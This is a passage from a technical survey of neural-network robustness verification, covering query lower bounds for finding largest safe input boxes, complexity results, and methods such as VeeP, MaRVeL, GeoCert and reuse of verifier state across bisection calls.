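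A box with nine or fewer free features is always safe, because it contains no input with ten 1s. A box with eleven or more is always unsafe, because it contains at least eleven such inputs and at most one of them is the exception. A box with ten free features contains only one input with ten 1s, so it is safe only if that input is the exception.

The exception therefore affects only the answer to the call on the exceptional box itself. There are C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways to choose ten features out of 20, and an algorithm that skips even one of them can't determine whether the largest safe box contains 1,024 inputs or 512. In general, the search may need C(n, n/2) calls for n features, which is about 3 × 10²³⁴ for 784 features. In the 20-feature example, the deletion algorithm finds a maximal box in only 20 calls, usually one with 512 inputs.

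Counterexamples don't help. When the oracle answers no for a box with ten free features, the only counterexample it can return is the one input with ten 1s. A larger box has several counterexamples, but whichever one the oracle returns rules out only one more candidate for the exception. Running the network on single inputs also rules out one candidate at a time.

This reasoning goes back to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which studies how many questions it takes to identify an unknown set. SAFE(R) is what Angluin calls a subset query, which asks whether R lies inside the unknown set and returns a counterexample if it doesn't. Angluin proves that if the unknown set is one of N possible sets, and every two of them have the same elements in common, identifying it takes at least N − 1 subset queries in the worst case.

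The 20-feature example fits this description because each possible exception gives a different set of safe inputs, and any two of these sets share exactly the inputs that don't have ten 1s. Angluin's lower bounds assume that the algorithm can only query sets on the original list of possibilities, but for subset queries the proof of this lemma works for any region, so calls on regions other than boxes wouldn't help either.

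### Settling for a nearly largest box

In the example, the box that deletion finds is at worst half as large as the best one. The gap is much larger in a variation with 40 features, 20 of which form a hidden group. An input is unsafe if it has exactly ten 1s and at least one of them is outside the hidden group. All other inputs are safe.

The box that frees the hidden group contains 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs. A call on a box with ten or more free features returns yes only if all of them belong to the hidden group, which is true for at most one in 4,588 of the possible hidden groups. An algorithm that makes fewer than 4,588 of these calls may therefore get a no every time. The largest box it can then guarantee is safe has nine free features and 512 inputs, even though a safe box 2,048 times as large exists.

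Both the number of calls and the gap between the box found and the best box grow exponentially. With 784 features, a hidden group of 392 and unsafe inputs with 196 ones, the algorithm may need more than 10⁷³ calls to find a box more than 2⁻¹⁹⁷ times the size of the best one. The counterexamples the oracle returns don't lower this bound, because each one rules out no more hidden groups than the smallest of these boxes would.

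Maximising a box's shortest side can be as hard as maximising its volume, even though the shortest side looks similar to the distance from x to the nearest face. Suppose that each of 20 features is 0, 1 or 2, and that x is 1 everywhere. Let all the corners (the inputs containing only 0s and 2s) be unsafe except one, and let all other inputs be safe. The only safe box with no side of length zero is then the one that stretches from x to the safe corner. Finding it can take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 calls.

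The nearest-face measure avoids this difficulty because its best score is the critical radius, which in this case is 0. Any safe box gets that score, including the one that contains only x. A user who wants every feature to be able to vary would probably prefer the hidden box, but finding it takes a very large number of oracle calls.

### A difficult search on a simple network

The networks in these examples don't have to be complicated. Four ReLUs are enough for the one with 20 features. If s is the number of 1s in the input, then

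max(0, s − 9) − 2 max(0, s − 10) + max(0, s − 11)

equals 1 when s is 10, and 0 for every other whole number. A fourth ReLU handles the exception. It computes max(0, a − b − 9), where a is the number of 1s among the ten exceptional features and b is the number of 1s among the others. This is 1 for the exceptional input and 0 for all others. The network subtracts it from the first expression and classifies the input as unsafe if the result is 1.

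Reading the weights of the fourth ReLU reveals which features are exceptional, because their weights are +1 and the others are −1. Only an algorithm that learns about the network through SAFE needs the 184,756 calls.

### Why enclosing boxes are easier

Finding the smallest enclosing box, which contains every input of class c, takes a polynomial number of calls. Papamichail and colleagues prove strong intractability results for finding the largest safe box in their work on interval certifications.

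The difference arises because, if two boxes both contain every input of class c, their overlap is also a box that contains every such input. The overlap of all enclosing boxes is therefore an enclosing box that lies inside all the others. It is the smallest by volume, by shortest side and by any other measure that never increases when a box shrinks, so we don't need to choose between them.

Safe boxes would have a single best box in the same way only if the smallest box covering any two safe boxes were also safe. In the two-feature example, the 8-by-8 and 12-by-6 boxes are safe, but the smallest box covering both is not. Balls around x don't have this problem because they are nested.

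The smallest enclosing box is unique, so an algorithm can find each face separately. For example, the upper limit of z₁ is the highest value of z₁ among inputs of class c. The algorithm finds it by bisecting on a threshold t, checking at each step whether any input with z₁ > t has class c. A verifier can do this check by searching that region for an input of class c, whereas for SAFE it searches for an input of any other class.

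In the two-feature example, with whole-number positions for the faces, each lower limit takes three calls and each upper limit takes four. After 14 calls, the algorithm has found the 20-by-12 box, which has an area of 240. The blue region has an area of 140, and the largest safe box has an area of 72.

Finding the smallest enclosing box for an MNIST image takes at most 11,760 calls, the same maximum as for a maximal safe box. But the faces of the smallest enclosing box, unlike those of a safe box, don't depend on each other, so a user with enough computers could bisect them all at once and finish in eight rounds.

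However, the smallest enclosing box may not be very informative. For most image classifiers, it is probably the whole input space or close to it. The box limits a pixel's range only if no image of class c has that pixel at its darkest, or none has it at its brightest, and images that look like random noise count too. In the 20-feature example, the box is the whole space because the all-zeros input and the all-ones input both have class c. Enclosing boxes seem more useful for networks with a few meaningful features, such as income or age.

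### How much depends on the question

Angluin gives an example of how much the type of query matters. The unknown set contains a single string of n bits, and the algorithm can ask about sets that contain one string. With subset queries, each no rules out only the string in the query, so for 20 bits the search can take 1,048,575 queries. A superset query asks whether a set contains the whole unknown set and, if the answer is no, returns a missing element, so the algorithm knows the string after one query.

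A similar method works for the 20-feature network. The algorithm could use the oracle to check whether every input with exactly ten 1s has a class other than c. If one of them has class c, the verifier returns it, and that input is the exception. This takes one call instead of 184,756, but only if the oracle accepts this region, which isn't a box.

A more general oracle would decide whether there is a safe box with at least k free features. With 20 features, the largest number of free features is between 0 and 20, so bisection on k finds it in five calls. With 784 features, it takes ten calls.

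If the oracle also accepts a list of features that have to be free, 20 more calls are enough to find the box itself. The algorithm goes through the features in order and calls the oracle to check whether a safe box of the best size can have each one free along with those already on the list. If so, it adds the feature to the list.

Bisection would also work for volume, but it would take more calls. With 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels, there are 256⁷⁸⁴ = 2⁶²⁷² possible images, so finding the largest number of inputs a safe box can contain would take up to 6,272 calls.

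But this new oracle must answer a much harder question. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) determines how hard both questions are for three kinds of classifier with 0/1 features. It describes a box by its fixed features, and its term for these is a sufficient reason for the prediction.

| Classifier | Is this box safe? | Is there a safe box with at least k free features? |
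|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a network with no hidden layer) | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Free binary decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems that are in NP if an algorithm can call an NP oracle in a single step. Finding a box is in this class because an algorithm can guess the box and check it with one call. Complexity theorists widely believe that Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP. They also doubt that an efficient algorithm could solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ with polynomially many calls to an NP oracle.

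If they are right, no efficient algorithm can use polynomially many calls to a verifier to find the best box for every ReLU network, even if it also reads the weights. The four-ReLU network is an easy case. By comparison, Barceló and colleagues show that deciding whether changing at most k features can flip the prediction is only NP-complete for ReLU networks. This is the critical-radius problem for 0/1 features.

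For decision diagrams, checking whether a box is safe takes polynomial time, but deciding whether a large enough safe box exists is still NP-complete. A faster verifier would therefore not remove the difficulty of finding the best box.

Perceptrons are easy because the effects of the features add up. Freeing a feature can lower the score of the predicted class by up to a fixed amount, whichever other features are free. Without making any calls, an algorithm can free the features with the smallest effects first and stop just before the total would change the prediction.

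### When all the counterexamples are known

Researchers in computational geometry study a version of the problem without an oracle. *Faster Algorithms for Largest Empty Rectangles and Boxes* (2021) defines the task as finding the largest-volume box with none of n given points in its interior. If the points are the unsafe inputs, this is the problem that remains after a search has found all of them.

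Backer and Keil proved that finding the largest empty box is NP-hard when the number of dimensions d can vary, as *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points* (2009) notes. The 2021 paper adds that the problem is W[1]-hard with respect to d, like verification. According to *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension* (2011), the fastest exact algorithm at the time took slightly more than nᵈ steps.

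The 2009 paper also gives an approximation algorithm that runs in nearly linear time in the number of points, n, when there are few dimensions. Each additional dimension multiplies the running time by a factor proportional to log n, so the algorithm is a big improvement for five features but still impractical for 784.

For neural networks, *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) seeks a box with a large volume but does not guarantee the largest. Its boxes extend equally far on both sides of x, but the distance can differ between features. In the two-feature example, the best box of this kind extends 4.5 in each direction for z₁ and 2.25 for z₂. Its area is 40.5, compared with 36 for the critical ball and 72 for the largest safe box.

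The algorithm replaces the exact safety requirement with an approximate verifier's bounds on the class scores. These bounds change gradually with the side lengths, so their gradient shows which sides the algorithm can lengthen while reducing the margin least. Binary search would be enough if all features shared one distance, but with a separate distance for each feature, the algorithm needs the gradient to choose a direction. The resulting boxes had larger volumes than the balls found with the same kind of bounds, and networks trained to be robust had larger boxes than ordinary networks.

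## What is gained when the oracle returns more than yes or no?

To answer SAFE, a verifier often computes more than a yes or no, such as how close the network came to changing its prediction. A search can use this extra information to choose its next region better.

An example network has one feature z, a whole number from 0 to 63, and the reference input is x = 0. The margin of blue over red is 30 − z − max(0, z − 10), and the class is blue while the margin is above 0. The margin falls by 1 per step up to z = 10 and by 2 per step after that, so it reaches 0 at z = 20, and the critical radius is 19. Bisection takes six calls, the first of them on the interval from 0 to 32. The table shows how a search could continue after that first call, depending on the kind of answer the oracle returns.

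| What the oracle returns | First answer | Next proposal | Calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | no | 0 to 16 | 6 |
| A counterexample | z = 26, for example | 0 to 13 | 4 or 5 |
| The lowest margin | −24 | 0 to 18 | 4 |
| The weakest point | z = 32 | 0 to 19 | 3 |
| The nearest counterexample | z = 20 | none | 1 |

A counterexample at 26 rules out every interval that reaches 26, while a bare no rules out only those that reach 32. With margins, the search can draw a straight line from 30 at z = 0 to −24 at z = 32. The line crosses zero near 18, and repeating this with the margin at 18 gives 20. The weakest point is the input in the region with the lowest margin. Running the network there also gives the slope, which is −2, so a single call is enough to predict that the margin reaches zero twelve steps back, at 20. The search then only has to confirm that 19 is safe and 20 is not.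 (With one feature, it would of course be simpler to run the network on all 64 values.)

Only the nearest counterexample is certain to save calls. Suppose the margin is 1 at every whole number up to the critical radius and −1 at every whole number beyond it. The lowest margin then gives no more information than a yes or no, and neither does a counterexample or weakest point if the oracle returns the far end of the interval. The minimum of six calls for 64 candidates still applies to such networks. Margins help in practice because they usually change gradually.

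### Predicting the next step from margins

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, used margins in VeeP, a system that verifies robustness to changes in an image's brightness, contrast, hue, saturation or lightness. Its oracle is GPUPoly, a fast incomplete verifier that often fails when the range of changes is wide. VeeP therefore splits the range into consecutive parts and verifies them one at a time. If a part is too long, GPUPoly fails and the call is wasted, but shorter parts take more calls to cover the range.

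For a part of length δ, VeeP predicts the lower bound on the margin that GPUPoly will return and the speed, measured as length proved per second. It models the bound as α + β·exp(γδ), because the bound tends to fall faster and faster as the part gets longer. On large networks the time per call grows roughly like exp(κδ), so VeeP models the speed as proportional to δ·exp(−κδ). VeeP fits both curves to its recent calls, runs the network once at the start of the new part, and picks the length with the highest predicted speed among those with a positive predicted margin. If a part fails, VeeP tries a shorter one, and it stops when a part of length 0.00001 fails.

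In one example, the task was to verify a brightness change of up to 0.2 on an ImageNet photo. The first two parts of this range had preset lengths of 0.0001 and 0.001. GPUPoly proved both, and the fitted curves gave a length of 0.0028 for the third.

VeeP minimises total time rather than the number of calls. The speed curve peaks when each part has length δ = 1/κ. Parts twice that long would halve the number of calls, but each call would take about 2.7 times as long, so the total time would rise by 36%.

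Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared VeeP with branch and bound, which halves a part of the range whenever it fails to verify that part, and with splitting the range into equal parts. All three methods used GPUPoly. The target was the nearest adversarial example that a grid search found, so 100% means that a method verified everything up to that point. Each row of the table gives averages over 50 images, and most rows had a limit of 90 minutes per image.

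| Network and change | VeeP | Branch and bound | Equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 100%, 0.5 min | 100%, 1.2 min | 98%, 4.1 min |
| CIFAR-10, hue | 99%, 28 min | 62%, 59 min | 77%, 49 min |
| ImageNet, hue | 78%, 41 min | 25%, 67 min | 37%, 68 min |
| ImageNet, lightness | 93%, 65 min | 17%, 83 min | 52%, 71 min |
| Average of all 14 tests | 96%, 29 min | 74%, 54 min | 73%, 62 min |

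On two of the networks, with no time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and 10.2 times as fast as splitting into equal parts. It took only 1.2 times as long as an idealised search that always used the best next length, so better predictions of that length would have saved little more time.

### Growing a box from its weakest points

A margin shows how close a box is to becoming unsafe, but not which of its faces to move. The gradient-based method of Liu, Tomioka and Cevher finds a direction from an approximate verifier's bounds, which can be loose. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (2023), also by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, introduced MaRVeL, which gets its direction from the weakest points that a mixed-integer solver returns. MaRVeL starts with the box that contains only x and repeats four steps:

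1. Run DeepPoly, a fast incomplete verifier, to rule out as many rival classes as possible. For each remaining class, solve a mixed-integer program for the lowest margin in the box and the weakest point.
2. If the box is safe, save it. If not, go back to the last safe box and freeze every face that a counterexample lay beyond.
3. Run the network at the weakest points to get the gradient of the margin there, with more weight on points with lower margins.
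4. Move the unfrozen faces a small step in a direction that both enlarges the box and raises the margin at the weakest points.

If the margin at a weakest point falls as some feature rises, the size term in step 4 pushes both limits of that feature outwards, while the margin term pushes both of them down. The upper limit then rises more slowly and the lower limit falls faster, so the box shifts away from the side where the margin is lower. MaRVeL reduces the weight of the margin term whenever the box stops growing or becomes unsafe. It finishes when every face is frozen or that weight becomes very small.

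Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with a network that has two features between −1 and 1, and the input (0.075, 0.93). At round 25, the box reaches the upper limit of the second feature, so its upper face freezes. By round 55, the weakest point is (0.075, 0.66), close to the boundary with class 8, and the gradient there points towards growing the box to the right and upwards. At round 89, the solver returns the counterexample (0.88, 0.649), which freezes the right and lower faces, and at round 90 another counterexample freezes the left face. The final box runs from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first feature and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. The average side of the best possible box is only 7% longer.

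Positioning the four faces one at a time by bisection, to a tolerance of 0.001, would take at most 39 yes/no calls. MaRVeL takes 90 rounds, so it doesn't save calls here, although the greedy face-by-face search might end in a worse box. The comparison is probably different with 784 pixels, because MaRVeL can move all 1,568 faces in each round, while bisection moves only one at a time.

The next table gives the average side length of the boxes found within an hour, alongside that of the boxes from an earlier method by Li, Ji and colleagues, which relies on the approximate verifier CROWN. It also gives the width of the largest ball each verifier could prove safe.

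| Network | MaRVeL's box | Ball, same verifier | Earlier box | Ball, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, 100 ReLUs | 0.91 (42 min) | 0.35 | 0.17 (0.1 min) | 0.16 |
| MNIST, 100 ReLUs | 0.196 (42 min) | 0.073 | 0.027 (0.5 min) | 0.024 |
| MNIST, 200 ReLUs | 0.100 (33 min) | 0.068 | 0.025 (4 min) | 0.020 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 500 ReLUs | 0.037 (22 min) | 0.028 | 0.015 (1 min) | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10, 800 ReLUs | 0.047 (21 min) | 0.015 | 0.007 (3 min) | 0.002 |

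Across the fully connected networks, MaRVeL's boxes had sides about five times as long as those of earlier methods, but MaRVeL took about 20 times as much time to run. Much of the improvement came from the more accurate verifier, not the weakest points. On the larger MNIST network, MaRVeL's box was four times as wide as the earlier one, but a plain ball proved with MaRVeL's verifier was 2.7 times as wide. On the malware network, the shape of the box contributed more than the verifier.

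MaRVeL can also freeze too many faces. Freezing one of the faces that a counterexample lies beyond is enough to exclude it, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that freezing as few faces as possible leads to a maximal box if the steps are small and the verifier is exact. In practice that rule took too many rounds, so MaRVeL freezes every face that the counterexample lies beyond and loses the guarantee of a maximal box. On larger networks it also replaces some ReLUs with approximations and limits each mixed-integer program to 100 seconds. The boxes are still safe, but some could probably grow further.

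### One harder call instead of a bisection

The usual mixed-integer program for robustness fixes a region around x and minimises the margin inside it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) also uses a program that minimises the distance from x to an input that the network assigns to another class. For ℓ∞ distance, this adds one variable ε and linear constraints that keep each feature within ε of its value in x. The binary variables for the ReLUs stay the same, and the minimum ε is the distance to the nearest counterexample.

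The one-feature network has a single ReLU, h = max(0, z − 10), so there are only two cases to check. If the ReLU is inactive, z is at most 10 and the margin is at least 20, so there is no counterexample. If it is active, the margin is 40 − 2z, which is 0 or less only when z is at least 20. The smallest z that gives a counterexample is therefore 20, and finding it takes no bisection.

Finding the nearest counterexample is usually harder than checking a fixed region. A solver needs limits on each ReLU's input, and these are tight when the region is small, but a search for the nearest counterexample has to start with a region large enough to contain one. In the example, if the switch can take fractional values and z can be anything up to 63, the solver can prove only that the distance is at least 16.3. If a counterexample at 26 is already known, z can be limited to 26, and the bound improves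 to 18.6. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) describes minimum-distance problems as "considerably more difficult" than problems with a fixed region. Its smaller MNIST networks were the only ones on which every formulation it compared could solve them.

An exact distance removes the uncertainty between upper and lower bounds, which can be large. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) bounded the critical radius from above with an attack and from below by bisection with approximate verifiers. On ten MNIST images, the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. With a gap that large, it is hard to tell whether a defence makes a network more robust or only makes attacks fail. *Provably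 Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification on small MNIST networks and found that adversarial training had increased their robustness against every possible attack.

*LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the minimum-distance call faster. It first runs a continuous optimiser without switches, then solves a mixed-integer program with switches only for the ReLUs whose state is still ambiguous. On three-layer networks with 894 neurons, this took 1.3 seconds for MNIST and 6.0 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 10.5 and 17.5 seconds for a mixed-integer program that used CROWN's bounds.

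However, the computed distance is the true minimum only if the other ReLUs have the same states at the nearest counterexample as in the optimiser's solution. Otherwise it may be too large, and a ball of that radius would contain counterexamples. The reported errors were small (0.004 and 0.0009), but it would be sensible to check the ball with a final SAFE call.

LEVIS also moves the centre of the ball. If the one-feature network turned red at −4 as well as at 20, the nearest counterexample to x = 0 would be 4 away. Averaging the counterexamples on the two sides moves the centre to 8, where the distance is 12. On a power-grid problem with three features, this gave radii three to nine times as large as those from two methods with a fixed centre. With several features, the final ball may not contain x, so it describes a safe operating range rather than the robustness of one input.

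### Walking through the linear pieces

*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) presents GeoCert, an algorithm that finds the exact distance without switches. GeoCert moves outwards through the pieces on which the network is linear, starting with the piece that contains x. It computes the distance from x to each wall of that piece, which takes one linear program per wall for ℓ∞ balls, and puts the walls in a queue ordered by distance. It then repeatedly takes out the nearest wall. If the class changes at that wall, its distance is the answer. If not, GeoCert enters the piece on the other side and adds its walls to the queue.

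In the one-feature network, x lies in the piece from 0 to 10. The wall at 10 is where the ReLU switches on, and the class stays blue there, so GeoCert enters the next piece. The nearest wall is now at 20, where the class changes, so the search ends.

GeoCert can't miss a counterexample closer to x than the one it stops at. A straight line from x to the closer counterexample would cross only walls that are no further from x than that counterexample, so GeoCert would open every piece along the line before stopping at anything further away. Jordan and colleagues also prove that neighbouring pieces meet along whole walls. Crossing a wall normally switches exactly one ReLU, which makes the next piece easy to find.

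The distance of the wall that GeoCert has just taken from its queue is a proven lower bound on the answer, so a user can stop early and still have a valid safe radius. Margins tighten this bound. In the example, the margin never falls by more than 2 per step, so a margin of 30 at x means the class can't change before distance 15. At the wall at distance 10 the margin is 20, so any change beyond that wall is at distance 20 or more. Ordering the queue by these estimates lets GeoCert skip pieces in which the network is still far from changing its prediction.

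In the worst case, GeoCert still has to open an exponential number of pieces. On two networks with 70 and 40 ReLUs that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, it found the same ℓ∞ distances as a mixed-integer program but was slower. GeoCert took 1.3 seconds on one network and 4.0 on the other, while the mixed-integer program took 0.9 and 0.7. Fast-Lip, an incomplete method, took about 0.01 seconds but gave radii roughly 30% too small.

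On a third network, neither exact method could finish in five minutes. Jordan and colleagues list five images for which GeoCert had by then proved radii between 1.36 and 2.50, while the mixed-integer program had proved 1.0 or 2.0. The comparison somewhat favours GeoCert, because the mixed-integer program tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not report any value in between.

### Converting one kind of call into another

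When there are 256 possible radii, finding the nearest counterexample takes one call to a minimum-distance oracle or eight calls to a yes/no oracle, using bisection. These counts don't show which method is better, because one minimum-distance call does as much as the whole bisection. To compare a search that makes 10 minimum-distance calls with one that makes 60 yes/no calls, we could count each minimum-distance call as eight yes/no calls, for a total of 80. But eight is an upper limit, since the search may not need the exact distance every time.

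A yes/no oracle can also find the lowest margin in a box if it accepts a threshold, as in "does the margin stay above 5 everywhere in this box?". Ten such calls narrow the range containing the lowest margin to about a thousandth of its initial width, and the last counterexample is close to a weakest point. At ten calls per round, MaRVeL's 90 rounds in the two-feature example would take at least 900 yes/no calls, compared with 39 for settling the faces by bisection.

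Call counts are therefore comparable only between algorithms whose oracles return the same kind of answer. VeeP and branch and bound meet this condition because both run GPUPoly, although branch and bound ignores the margins that GPUPoly returns. MaRVeL and the greedy search do not meet it. GeoCert makes no calls to a verifier, so its work would have to be counted in linear programs.

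## When do fewer calls fail to save time?

Suppose an input's critical radius r is a whole number from 0 to 15, and the verifier takes 1 second to refute a ball but 100 seconds to prove one safe. If r is 3, bisection tests the radii 8, 4, 2 and 3. The first two calls are refutations and the last two are proofs, so the search takes 202 seconds. A search that starts at 15 and moves down one radius at a time makes 13 calls, but only the last one is a proof, so it finishes in 112 seconds.

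Bisection is faster than the scan only if the radius r is 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. It takes up to 400 seconds, while the scan takes at most 114.

### Searching when proofs take longer

*(α, β) Fibonacci Search* (2010) studies binary search in which the two answers have different costs, and proves a lower bound on the cost in the worst case. In our example, let G(k) be the largest number of radii that a search can tell apart in k seconds. If k is below 100, G(k) is 1, because any call might turn out to be a proof and take too long. From 100 seconds on,

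G(k) = G(k − 1) + G(k − 100).

The first term is the number of radii that the search can still tell apart after a refutation, and the second is the number after a proof. This gives G(100) = 2, G(101) = 3 and so on to G(114) = 16, so no yes/no search can guarantee an answer for 16 radii in less than 114 seconds. The scan is therefore the best possible search here, although it can take 15 calls.

With 256 radii, bisection takes up to 800 seconds and the scan up to 354, but the formula gives a minimum worst-case time of 216 seconds. A search that achieves this minimum tests radius 238 first. After each refutation it moves down by 17, then 16, then 15 and so on, until it is moving one radius at a time. After its first proof, it returns to just below the last refuted radius and scans down from there. This search can make 102 calls, compared with 8 for bisection, but its worst-case time is about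 a quarter of bisection's.

Planning such a search requires a rough estimate of how long its calls will take. Kaulen, König and Hoos predict how long branch-and-bound verifiers will run in order to save computing resources, and similar predictions might help here.

### How long calls take in practice

Proofs often take longer than refutations. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) gives times for single calls on a binarized network, whose units have only two outputs. On 15 CIFAR-10 images, a mixed-integer solver found nine counterexamples, seven of them in under 2 seconds and the slowest in 87. It produced only one proof, in 9 seconds, and timed out after an hour on the other five images. A different method proved two of those five safe, one in about 10 minutes and the other in about 20.

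The gap between proof and refutation times depends on the verifier. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the general-purpose mixed-integer solver SYMPHONY on small MNIST networks. Among the calls that finished on one of these networks, proofs averaged 730 seconds and refutations 142. But most calls that should have ended in a refutation ran out of time. Bosman, Liu and colleagues suggest this is because SYMPHONY lacks the adversarial attacks that specialised verifiers use to find counterexamples quickly.

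Call time also depends on the radius. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies that a prediction stays the same when any few pixels change. With a half-hour limit on most networks, it verified 99.8% of the test cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five. A 784-pixel image has about 80 million sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. For ℓ∞ balls, *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) found that calls on the same network became slower as the radius grew. At a fixed radius, calls were faster on networks trained to withstand larger changes.

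One reason is that a larger ball usually contains more unstable ReLUs, which are active for some inputs in the ball and inactive for others. In the earlier network with h₁ = max(0, z), h₂ = max(0, z + 1) and reference input 0, only h₁ is unstable in the ball of radius 0.5, because z + 1 is always positive there, but both are unstable in the ball of radius 2. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), the worst-case number of subproblems grows like 2ᵁ, where U is the number of unstable ReLUs. Ten more unstable ReLUs can therefore make a call take about a thousand times longer.

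A verifier can still quickly refute robustness on a very large ball, since the ball probably contains many counterexamples. Calls tend to be slowest near the critical radius, where a safe ball is only just safe and an unsafe one contains few counterexamples. Bosman, Liu and colleagues saw many of their time-outs near this radius. Kresse and colleagues tested logic-gate networks for global robustness, and their search over confidence thresholds generally took longest when the allowed change to the inputs was smallest.

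A smaller tolerance adds more time than the call count suggests, because the few extra calls it requires are the closest to the critical radius. Those calls may well take longer than all the earlier ones put together.

### Reusing proofs from larger balls

Bisection tests a series of nested balls, so a verifier that starts each call from scratch repeats a lot of work. Elsaleh and colleagues reduce this repetition by having Marabou store conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states for which it has proved that no counterexample exists. In later calls, a SAT solver compares the stored conflicts with the ReLU states fixed at each node of the search tree, and can then discard the node or deduce the states of other ReLUs.

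A conflict stays valid if the region shrinks, but not necessarily if it grows. In the network with h₁ and h₂, the verifier proved that the ball of radius 2 has no counterexample with h₁ active. A call on the ball of radius 1 can therefore skip the case where h₁ is active. A call on the ball of radius 3 can't rely on the proof, because it didn't cover the inputs outside the ball of radius 2.

How much a bisection can reuse therefore depends on the oracle's answers. When it tests 8, 4, 2 and 3, the call at 3 can use conflicts from 8 and 4, but not from 2. If r were 15, the calls would be at 8, 12, 14 and 15, and none could reuse any conflicts.

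Elsaleh and colleagues searched for the critical radius of each of 1,000 MNIST images to within 0.001. Storing conflicts cut the average time per image from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of completed searches from 160 to 185.

The speedup was larger, 1.92 times, when the search split a region in half after each time-out. Each half lies inside the original region, so every conflict found for the region also holds in each half. This test used 491 questions from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller, and the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds.

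Reusing conflicts had almost no benefit when explaining traffic-sign classifications. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any reusable conflicts. On those 70, the explanations found within the time limit fixed 844 features on average, compared with 849 without reuse. Once the verifier has allowed a group of features to vary, the search tests a different group, and the new region doesn't lie inside the old one.

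### Reusing the splits

FaVeX, an algorithm by De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, stores the cases into which the last verifier call split the problem (the leaves of the verifier's search tree). The next call starts with these cases instead of the whole problem. This is sound for any new region, larger or smaller, because the cases together cover every combination of ReLU states. The verifier still has to prove each case for the new region, so reusing the cases saves only the work of finding the splits.

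The table shows the average time per explanation for a search that tests features in batches. The fully connected network has 100 ReLUs, and the two convolutional networks have about 25,000 and 230,000.

| Network | From scratch (seconds) | With stored leaves (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 477 | 275 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 198 | 111 |
| MNIST, smaller convolutional | 1,027 | 1,041 |
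| CIFAR-10, smaller convolutional | 1,367 | 1,374 |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 9,165 | 9,116 |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional | 8,284 | 8,231 |

Storing leaves made computing explanations more than 1.7 times as fast on the fully connected networks, but made almost no difference on the others. De Palma and colleagues think the other networks have so many ReLUs that a split that helps one call is unlikely to help the next. Storing too many leaves can also slow the search. On the smaller MNIST network, the full FaVeX algorithm took 786 seconds with unlimited storage and 613 seconds with a limit of 25 leaves.

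FaVeX also reuses failed attacks. It keeps the input that came closest to changing the class and starts the next attack from there, varying only the newly freed features. Any counterexample the attack finds is genuine, since the verifier runs the network on it. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, adding this attack cut the average time from 275 to 55 seconds. On the larger convolutional networks, it cut the time by 41% on MNIST but didn't help on CIFAR-10.

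Testing features in batches was slower than testing them one by one on three of the four convolutional networks, because so many batches failed that the search made more calls. FaVeX therefore stops using batches after the first failure on a single feature.

### Restarting the solver from an earlier call

Bosman, Liu and colleagues carried over SYMPHONY's internal state, a technique they call warm-starting. A new radius changes only the limits on the input features in their mixed-integer program. SYMPHONY has already solved a linear program at each node of its old search tree, and each solution also gives a valid bound for the new limits. It can therefore start with the old tree and a bound at every node, without solving those linear programs again.

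The solver also keeps its cuts, which are constraints that tighten the linear programs. All the stored information stays valid if the ball shrinks. If the ball grows, some of it may no longer hold, and the solver may have to reopen parts of the tree it had discarded. A different image or network changes more of the program, so the solver can keep the structure of the tree but has to recompute the bounds.

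Warm-starting saved the most time when both balls were safe and the second was larger than the first. Bisection also proves balls safe in this order, and learned conflicts can't help in this case. On the three MNIST networks, warm-starting cut the average time for the second call by 89% to 97%, in one case from 538 to 16 seconds.

For pairs of unsafe balls, warm-starting raised the average time from 142 to 731 seconds and made 116 of 120 calls slower. The paper's conclusion gives the overall count as 301 slower cases out of 1,128, but its results table adds up to 212 out of 2,455.

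Reusing the solver's state from a different image cut the average time by about 85%, and reusing it from a different network cut it by 64%. But with a different network, most of the gain came from calls that had previously timed out, and 43 of the 133 calls became slower. All of these comparisons use SYMPHONY as the baseline, which Bosman, Liu and colleagues say shouldn't count as state of the art. The gains could be smaller in α,β-CROWN, which already has better bounds and better ways of choosing splits.

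### Testing several inputs in one call

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reduces the number of calls by verifying the balls around several images together. This can make a call much harder, because a ReLU that is active for one image and inactive for another is unstable in the merged region. Four separate calls with 30 unstable ReLUs each have 4 × 2³⁰ = 2³² combinations of ReLU states in total, as many as one merged call with 32 unstable ReLUs. By this worst-case measure, merging the four calls saves work only if the merged call has at most 31 unstable ReLUs.

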